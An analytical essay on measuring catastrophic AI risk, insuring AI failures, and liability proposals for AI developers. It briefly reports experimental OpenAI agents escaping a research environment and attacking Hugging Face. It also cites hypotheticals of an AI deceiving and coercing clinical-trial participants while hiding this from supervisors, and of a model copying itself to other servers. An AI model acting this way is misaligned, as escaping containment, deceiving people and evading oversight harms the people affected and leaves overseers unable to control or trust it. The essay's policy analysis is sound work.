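Anthropic has changed its rules considerably. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions up to July. Between its two most recent risk reports, it also updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a revision may well improve the threshold, but a company that can rewrite its own limits can also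 relax one that is about to constrain it.

The rewritten policy introduced these risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk in light of both its models' capabilities and its safeguards, so they come closer to describing residual risk than a list of test results does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes most of the residual risk in words rather than numbers. On misalignment, for example, it claims that undetected, severe harmful tendencies that appear in all settings are "very unlikely", and that if a model did have them, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

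The implied risk depends on what these words mean. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance that a model has such tendencies and the mitigation fails is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.04%. In the same month, Anthropic raised its overall assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Outsiders can't tell from these labels how much its estimate rose.

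### How a misuse model works

To replace such words with numbers, an analyst has to connect what a model can do with what people would do with it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the organisation SaferAI, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack in six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the method. One example is a criminal gang that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom.
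2. Divide the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, using records of past attacks and a specialist's review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much a model could help. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
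6. Draw values repeatedly from the experts' ranges and multiply them, which gives a range for the total risk.

Small changes in the factors can add up to a large change in the total, as in this invented example.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
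| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $28.8 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage nearly triples. An attacker must complete several steps, such as breaking in, gaining more access and copying the data, so the chance of success is also a product, of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five steps and help from a model raises the chance of completing each from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing all five rises from 33% to 59%.

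Murray and colleagues estimated that total risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Their estimate was lower with AI in the other two, partly because AI tools were predicted to hinder skilled attackers. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for most scenarios. Human experts estimated only the scenario of ransomware against small companies, and their predicted increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

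### From a laboratory test to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies similar reasoning to a threat closer to Anthropic's decision, an individual or very small group that deliberately starts an epidemic. He asks what would happen if a trial found that a model enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if the model could also help them plan an attack. His estimates assume the developer has added no safeguards. Arrows show what changes with the model.

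| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would not be stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to carry it through | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Share who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

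(Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be stopped, but his results make sense only if it is the share who would not.)

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the three groups gives 0.0081 attempts a year without the model and 0.057 with it. Righetti assumes that one attempt in five would start an epidemic:

without the model: 0.0081 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16% a year

with the model: 0.057 × 0.2 ≈ 1.1% a year

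Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from simulations that draw each input from a range. He estimates that one such epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. In his simulations, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

These two figures are medians, and the 90% range around the second runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Because that range extends so far upwards, the mean is well above the median. It is about 58,000 deaths a year if the estimates roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that vary by large multiples. A company with a limit of 20,000 expected deaths would therefore appear to meet it if it used the median, even though the mean is over the limit.

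### Carrying the experts' disagreement through to a decision

Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. On some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The typical reviewer still came close to Righetti's estimates, putting the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without the AI model and 0.6% with it. But the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

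To show how the uncertainty affects a decision, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most half a percentage point to the annual chance of such an epidemic. The table shows what share of the added risk its safeguards would then have to remove. The limit is invented, and the low and high rows are rough estimates made by subtracting the ends of the published ranges.

| Estimate | Added risk without safeguards | Share that safeguards must remove |
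|---|---|---|
| Righetti, low | 0.13 points | None |
| Righetti, central | 0.9 points | 44% |
| Righetti, high | 11.35 points | 96% |
| Typical reviewer, low | 0.09 points | None |
| Typical reviewer, central | 0.5 points | None |
| Typical reviewer, high | 2.3 points | 78% |

So the same limit could permit a release with no safeguards or require safeguards that almost never fail. More testing of the model would reduce only part of this uncertainty, because some of it is about people. The typical forecaster put the share of science and engineering graduates who would attempt an attack without AI at between 0.01 and 1 per million. With the other inputs at Righetti's central values, that range alone means the annual chance of an epidemic started by a graduate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%.

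Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern among nine cybersecurity experts, who disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the no-AI baseline that all the experts had been given, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline.

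### Building a safety case

A company can bring such estimates and its test results together in a safety case. The case starts with a claim about a particular system and use, for instance that releasing this model with these safeguards will not add more than half a percentage point to the annual chance of an epidemic. Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each one, and explain at every step why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. They often draw this argument as a diagram.

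For this release, the smaller claims might be:

- The model gives no more help than the trial measured.
- The safeguards stop at least 96% of the people who try to get that help.
- The company would notice someone getting past the safeguards and cut them off.
- Nobody can steal the model and run it without safeguards.

If about 75 varied attempts all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the safeguards stop at least 96% of attempts. But the claim is about people, who can try again. The developer would have to explain in the safety case how the claim about people follows from the result about attempts, and might find that it does not.

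Feakins and colleagues criticise the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far for omitting such explanations. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument linking the results to the claim.

Their main objection is that these sketches deal almost entirely with the moment of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests confirm those choices. Frontier AI researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find enough to call it unsafe. Feakins and colleagues would start earlier, with decisions such as what to leave out of the training data. They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", used only to approve a decision already made. They add that the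 record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust AI versions that leave out the methods that made them work.

There are good reasons for the current practice, though. Aircraft engineers know what an engine is for, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, which means that much of the relevant evidence doesn't exist before then. Release is also when millions of people gain access to the model. Clymer and colleagues, whose paper is one of those under criticism, chose to focus on deployment and noted that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was "still little clarity" about what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. Feakins and colleagues themselves credit the field with rigorous evaluation methods.

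An incident in July 2026 supports the critics on timing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. A safety case limited to public release would not have covered those models. Anthropic's August report does cover internal use and describes a review before internal deployment. This is an improvement, although the review still starts after much of the training is over.

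### Who may accept the risk

Supporters of numerical limits argue that a company can't avoid having one. Koessler and colleagues point out that releasing a model means accepting some level of risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon. Raman and colleagues add that capability thresholds can contain an unstated risk tolerance. For example, Anthropic judged a model at CB-1 acceptable with certain safeguards, so it must have considered the remaining risk small enough, but it didn't state a figure that others could challenge.

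Other researchers doubt that the figures are reliable enough to base rules on. Jackson and colleagues conclude that nobody can list every way a general-purpose model may fail, and Adelard reached a similar conclusion about AI in nuclear plants. The estimates of epidemic risk support these doubts, since the top of Righetti's range is 85 times the bottom. A strict numerical limit would favor companies that chose the most optimistic experts to estimate their risk.

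That is a strong argument against letting a single estimate decide a release, but it does not make capability thresholds any more certain. The decision to require one set of safeguards for CB-1 and another for CB-2 depended on the same unknowns, including how many people would attempt an attack. Publishing a model at least lets readers see which assumptions matter. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate alone rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness to attack alone rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer that measures only laboratory skill could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

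A more basic objection is that no private company has the right to accept such a risk on everyone's behalf, however well it measures the risk. Four nonprofits made a version of this argument on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's law against unfair business practices. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they say the companies themselves assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation and have no reliable way to control their systems. They also argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying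 new models.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence for part of their case, because OpenAI failed to contain its models and, by its own account, learned of the attack from the victim days later. But neither the attack nor the executives' odds, which are personal opinions, show how likely a catastrophe is. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. His estimate covers the whole technology, so it does not indicate how much risk one release adds or how much a halt at five companies would remove. A halt would also delay the benefits of new models, and the US government fears that heavy regulation would help China catch up.

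The argument about consent doesn't depend on the odds of an epidemic, because the people who would die in one never agreed to the risk. A government could answer much of this objection by setting the risk limit itself, as it does for aircraft, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set it. The plaintiffs could reply that a limit is useless if nobody can show that a company has met it, and the evidence from the misuse models suggests that nobody can yet show this with much confidence.

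Some states have asked for conditions instead of a complete halt, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight other states sued to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If a court granted that request, it would have to decide what evidence is enough to lift the ban.

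## Commercial insurance for AI failures

Most businesses that use AI worry more about ordinary losses, such as compensating customers who relied on a chatbot's false promise, than about epidemics. They can pay an insurer a yearly premium to take on these losses, which puts a price on the risk.

### How an insurer sets a premium

A premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and a charge for capital. Capital is the money an insurer keeps available for bad years, and the investors who supply it want a return.

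An imaginary travel agency uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions. Each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw makes the agent give many travellers the wrong visa rules, and compensating them would cost $1 million. The expected loss is therefore $10,000 a year. Commission, administration and claims handling add $5,000.

The capital charge depends on who else the insurer covers. Suppose it has 500 customers like this one, and their agents fail independently. On average it will receive five claims a year, costing $5 million, and it will receive more than 12 in only about one year in 500. To be able to pay 12 claims, it needs $7 million beyond the expected losses, or $14,000 for each customer. If investors want 10% a year, the charge is $1,400:

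$10,000 + $5,000 + $1,400 = $16,400

### When customers share a model

If all 500 firms instead use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a flaw that hits every firm at once, each firm's expected loss is still $10,000 and the insurer's average bill is still $5 million a year. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $500 million in the other. It needs $495 million of capital beyond the expected losses, or $990,000 per customer.

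| Per firm | Independent failures | Five models, 100 firms on each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Capital charge | $1,400 | $19,000 | $99,000 |
| Premium | $16,400 | $34,000 | $114,000 |

Few firms would pay $114,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. An insurer that wrongly assumed the firms' losses were independent would charge each firm $16,400 a year and have about $12 million available when a shared flaw caused them all to lose money at once. It would go bankrupt, and each firm would receive about $24,000 of the $1 million it was owed.

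Insuring more firms doesn't reduce the capital needed for each one if they all use the same model. With 5,000 firms on one model, it stays at $990,000 per firm, whereas it falls to just over $4,000 if the firms are independent. Insurers call this build-up of linked losses "accumulation".

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents. The co-authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and Anthropic and OpenAI.

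According to their report, each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup is useful in an outage but less so against a flaw that nobody has noticed, because the developer has no reason to switch. Losses can also accumulate without any flaw in a model, for example if one court ruling widens the liability of every company that uses AI agents.

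Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that multiplies the expected loss by factors for the system's design, the customer's industry and accumulation. In the invented example, the accumulation factor would have to be about seven.

Insurers currently control accumulation by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now. The exclusion would keep the travel agency's premium low, but the policy would not cover losses from the flaw the agency fears most. It is also hard to apply because, without detailed logs, investigators often can't tell whether a false answer came from the model or from the way the agency had set it up.

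### Which AI risks are insurable

Insurers have long judged whether a private market can cover a risk by using criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce these to six criteria and apply them to individual AI threats. They state that they have no financial interest in the insurers they discuss.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Failure of a widely shared model |
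|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Someone can estimate their probability and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss is limited | Met | Not met |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
| Losses are not deliberate, and cover does not encourage carelessness | Met | Met |

Hallucination scores well partly because of how the table divides the risks. If thousands of firms pass on the same false answer from one model, their losses are correlated, but Leung and colleagues count that as a failure of a shared model rather than as hallucination. They also treat the largest loss from hallucination as limited because a policy or contract caps it. The cap limits only the insurer's loss, and the customer bears anything above it.

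The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI as a whole more harshly. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that it failed three of nine criteria: the maximum loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the customer and the insurer know. (His summary lists the frequency of losses in place of their average size.)

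Allen argues that no stable average exists, citing losses from one "underlying failure mode" that range from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's settlement over authors' copyrights. But these are different risks, and an insurer that priced them separately would face a much narrower range for each. This favours judging AI threats one by one.

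Leung and colleagues also mapped which threats the market covers. They paired 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination from public documents up to May 2026, using language models to help find sources. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Position | Meaning | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | The insurer's public material names the threat or clearly includes it | 243 |
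| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 |
| Excluded | The wording removes it | 91 |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 |

Of the 461 combinations with a position, 53% count as covered. Leung and colleagues call this an upper limit, because a threat counts as covered if a sales page mentions it, regardless of what the contract says. The sample also raises the figure, because 14 of the 26 products were included for offering AI cover. The 53% therefore does not indicate how much of the whole market covers AI.

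The number of products covering a threat also does not track how often that threat causes incidents. A companion study matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents. It found seven products covering model drift, the decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change, but no recorded incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. If a fraudster impersonates an executive on video, a deepfake policy may pay for the response but leave recovery of the stolen money to the firm's crime policy.

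### How insurers are excluding AI

Many older policies cover AI losses only because they don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". In March 2026 it accounted for over 90% of their exposure to AI agents, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers have not priced this risk and often cannot identify it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five said it had mature controls for autonomous agents.

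In January 2026, Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the basic policy that covers injury and damage to other people. Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policies for much of the US market.

- **CG 40 47** excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising out of generative AI.
- **CG 40 48** excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
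- **CG 35 08** excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, mostly with these forms, and regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to Allen. He lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG among them. Insurers may not use the exclusions even when they have permission, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. In July Verisk confirmed that it was considering further exclusions for AI agents.

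W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces wording that excludes claims arising out of "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". Allen objects that a claimant's lawyer could leave a company without cover just by mentioning AI. That could happen, but claimants usually want the defendant to have insurance that can pay them, so a careful lawyer would have good reason to leave AI out of the complaint unless the case needed it.

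Cyber insurers have mostly moved towards covering AI-related risks explicitly instead of excluding them. In *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, a broker told Davis that some had added wording to confirm that they still cover attacks carried out with AI.

### What "arising out of" might mean

Suppose a manufacturer uses a chatbot to write the instructions for a ladder, and a customer falls. If the instructions recommended a dangerous angle, the injury arose out of AI on almost any reading, but an injury caused by a badly welded rung did not. Cases in between are harder, such as a rung that failed because an engineer approved a faulty calculation drafted by AI. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so a loose causal link is enough, but they also tend to interpret an unclear exclusion against the insurer that wrote it.

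The definition of generative AI could also cause disputes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the definition in form CG 40 47 covers any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system that lets a whole run of defective products leave a factory. The manufacturer could argue that the system only sorts images and generates nothing, while the insurer could answer that a "pass" verdict is a response.

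Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that no leading case has yet settled how courts will read these exclusions. A lawyer interviewed for the article expects the first disputes to involve professional mistakes and claims against directors.

A policy without an exclusion does not guarantee payment either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. Those claims were not about AI, but they involved a new kind of harm that the policies did not mention.

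### What specialist policies cover

A few companies sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. Armilla covers poor performance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, with limits up to $25 million. AIUC covers hallucinations, data leaks and intellectual property infringement by AI agents, with limits up to $50 million.

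Some AI insurance excludes the firms that most need it. AXA XL added generative AI risks to its cyber insurance in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. The addition does not cover firms that rely on a service such as ChatGPT.

The travel agency can't expect to recover much of its $1 million loss from the model's developer. OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI separately protects customers against some copyright claims. If the agency had paid $20,000 in that period, it could recover at most $20,000.

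AI developers are short of insurance too. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

Specialist insurers generally advertise their coverage limits but quote prices case by case. Trout and colleagues call the products expensive and often narrow, a criticism made more credible because one of the sellers led the group. Demand seems strong, at least in principle. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI.

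### Linking tests to cover: AIUC-1

AIUC insures only customers certified against AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. An outside evaluator tests the agent every quarter, and the agent has to reach set scores. The standard also changes quarterly, because an annual questionnaire would soon be out of date.

Other standards require less than AIUC-1. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that compare an answer with its sources, and the agent must then pass third-party tests. NIST's framework lists hallucination as a risk but only recommends ways to reduce it. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention it. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them work for AIUC and say they tried to offset this conflict of interest by judging every standard by the same criteria.

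Suppose an insurer concludes from the tests that the travel agency's safeguards halve its yearly chance of a $1 million loss, from 1% to 0.5%. The expected loss falls from $10,000 to $5,000 a year, and the premium should fall by at least $5,000. But quarterly tests cannot measure a chance that small, so the discount depends on the insurer's judgement until there are enough claims to check it. The standard also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so certification does little to reduce accumulation risk.

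AIUC certifies its own insurance customers, but it has less financial incentive to test them strictly than an insurer that pays claims with its own money. Leung and colleagues describe it as a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies while other insurers supply the capital. Heavy claims would fall first on those insurers. AIUC might then lose their backing, but possibly only after years of selling policies.

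### Is the retreat slowing AI down?

Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in the United States. Many businesses, he says, will treat an activity they cannot insure almost as though it were illegal. He proposes four policies:

1. The government should build a database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports for routine failures and compulsory reports for severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
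2. Federal and state officials should recommend how broad exclusions may be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI.
3. The government should prepare to share losses too large for private insurers.
4. It should license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers know more about what they are covering.

The nonprofit Fathom paid for the research and developed the idea behind the fourth proposal. One of its staff also co-authored *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

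The evidence that a lack of insurance slows AI adoption is weak. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, which insurance would not prevent. Business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. This growth shows that firms adopted AI quickly with very little explicit cover, but it doesn't refute Allen, because most of the exclusions came later.

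Insurers reply that they don't have enough data to price AI risk. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market, most of the answers were based on opinion because insurers had collected so little data on how customers use AI. Insurers worry more about accumulation, in which one fault causes losses for many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, says insurers can't afford a single developer's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The invented premiums support his point, since better data on each firm would still leave the capital charge for a shared model at $99,000.

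The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyberattacks. Such growth is plausible for failures that affect one firm at a time. To cover a flaw in a model that many firms use, insurers would also need much more capital or customers spread across more models.

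The database looks like the best of the four proposals because it is cheap and would be useful whoever is right. Lloyd's set a precedent for the deadline for declaring cover when it required its insurers, from 2020, to state whether their policies covered cyberattacks. The deadline would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but businesses would learn about them before a loss.

### Did cyber insurance make companies safer?

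Allen hopes that insurers will make AI safer by rewarding good practice. He reports that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security in this way. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

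*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, takes the opposite view, arguing that insurers' questionnaires and discounts pushed many companies to improve their security. But a questionnaire shows only what an insurer asked for, so it can't establish whether attacks became rarer. Trout and colleagues also warn that customers often answer incorrectly.

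The two views are partly compatible. Insurers did eventually agree on minimum security measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have spread these measures much earlier and lessened the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. But when competition was keeping prices low, an insurer that insisted on better security risked losing the customer to a rival.

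Insurers have had more success in reducing risk in other fields, such as anaesthesia. In the 1970s, about 1 in 10,000 patients in the United States died from anaesthesia. Malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began to pool confidential claims and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices. By the 1990s the death rate had fallen to about 1 in 100,000, and Trout and colleagues count the project among the main reasons.

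AI agents can fail without anyone trying to defeat their safeguards, as in anaesthesia, or because attackers adapt to each new security measure, as criminals do. Pooled claims could show which tasks produce costly hallucinations, and that knowledge would stay useful until the models changed. Claims from prompt injection would become outdated faster, because attackers would move on to tricks that had not yet caused a claim.

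## Who pays for an AI catastrophe: proposals for liability and compulsory insurance

A large enough AI catastrophe would cost more than the developer responsible, or its insurer, could pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The developer can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only

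0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $500 million but the developer only $25 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million, a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the possible harm grows.

Ordinary insurance barely changes the result. Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC but wrote his 2025 article without its funding, estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. With that much cover, the developer and its insurer together would expect to pay $70 million. Trout also found, to his surprise, that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, though it could bankrupt many startups. For losses of that size, he thinks the largest developers have other, stronger reasons to take too little care. For a loss of $1 trillion,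 nearly every developer is judgment-proof.

### Punitive damages for near misses

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, explains that under current US law a victim usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one. Weil would apply strict liability, as courts already do for some unusually dangerous activities, so that the developer pays even if it was careful. He would also charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened.

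Strict liability still collects nothing from a bankrupt company. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk that nobody could insure. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

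compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

punitive damages: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, or $20 million per victim

A large developer could pay $2 billion, and the prospect of doing so would give it a reason to look for deception before deployment.

The developer's expected punitive damages equal the full expected harm only if a near miss is certain to occur. If only one such system in ten would have a smaller accident that revealed the danger, the developer expects to pay $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warnings. OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that warnings do occur but does not show what share of catastrophes would follow one.

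A developer might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

American law does not yet support this. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation (here 200 times), and Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law, and legislatures could also announce the rule before the first accident.

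Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates would vary so much that a developer might do better to spend on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair defence of estimating the risk, but it doesn't make awards predictable. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know roughly what a failure would cost it, and two juries' estimates of a 0.2% chance could easily differ tenfold.

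### When insurance makes an industry safer

Insurance can bring the cost forward, because the developer pays a premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong. But it creates moral hazard. Trout's 2025 article proposes a way to judge whether insurance will make a company more or less careful overall. He first asks how far the company's precautions fall short without insurance, since insurers can't improve on a company that already takes the right amount of care. He then compares the moral hazard with what insurers do to counter it, such as inspecting, charging more for bad practice and refusing cover.

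Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on preventing catastrophes, but competition leads it to spend $40 million. Once insured, it cuts this to $30 million. If the insurer demands another $35 million of precautions, spending rises to $65 million and insurance has made the public safer. If the insurer demands only $5 million, spending ends up at $35 million and the public is worse off.

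Trout finds that precautions fall furthest short for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Developers already have a reason to fix a chatbot that makes things up, because customers complain. But customers have much less reason to leave over the risk that a model still being tested might copy itself to other servers and commit crimes. Developers are also racing for market share, rivals can benefit from safety research they did not pay for, and the company that moves fastest may most underestimate the danger.

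Whether insurers would correct this depends on how the law is written. Insurers can reduce claims by making accidents rarer or by helping clients escape liability. Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff which found that lawyers hired through cyber insurers buried damaging information. Where liability depends on negligence, a single dominant insurer might also resist better safety standards, because clients that fell short of them would lose more lawsuits. Strict liability removes much of the benefit of burying information or resisting standards. But Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it can make insuring against injury so much more expensive that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect.

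### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory. He expects little from one of them, which would cover many AI companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. Insurers would compete for this business, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims to come in before working out the right price.

He prefers a law that covers only the few frontier developers and only named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, which could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The law would also bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Without that rule, Google or Microsoft could comply by moving money within the business, and no outsider would examine the risk.

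Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. He expects hardly anyone to offer more than $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint pool, at a higher price.

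A mutual would give its members a strong reason to watch one another. With five members and no reserves or outside reinsurance, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know more about the technology than any insurer does. But AI developers, unlike the power companies that inspected one another's reactors, compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineer in, so the mutual would probably need its own permanent inspectors.

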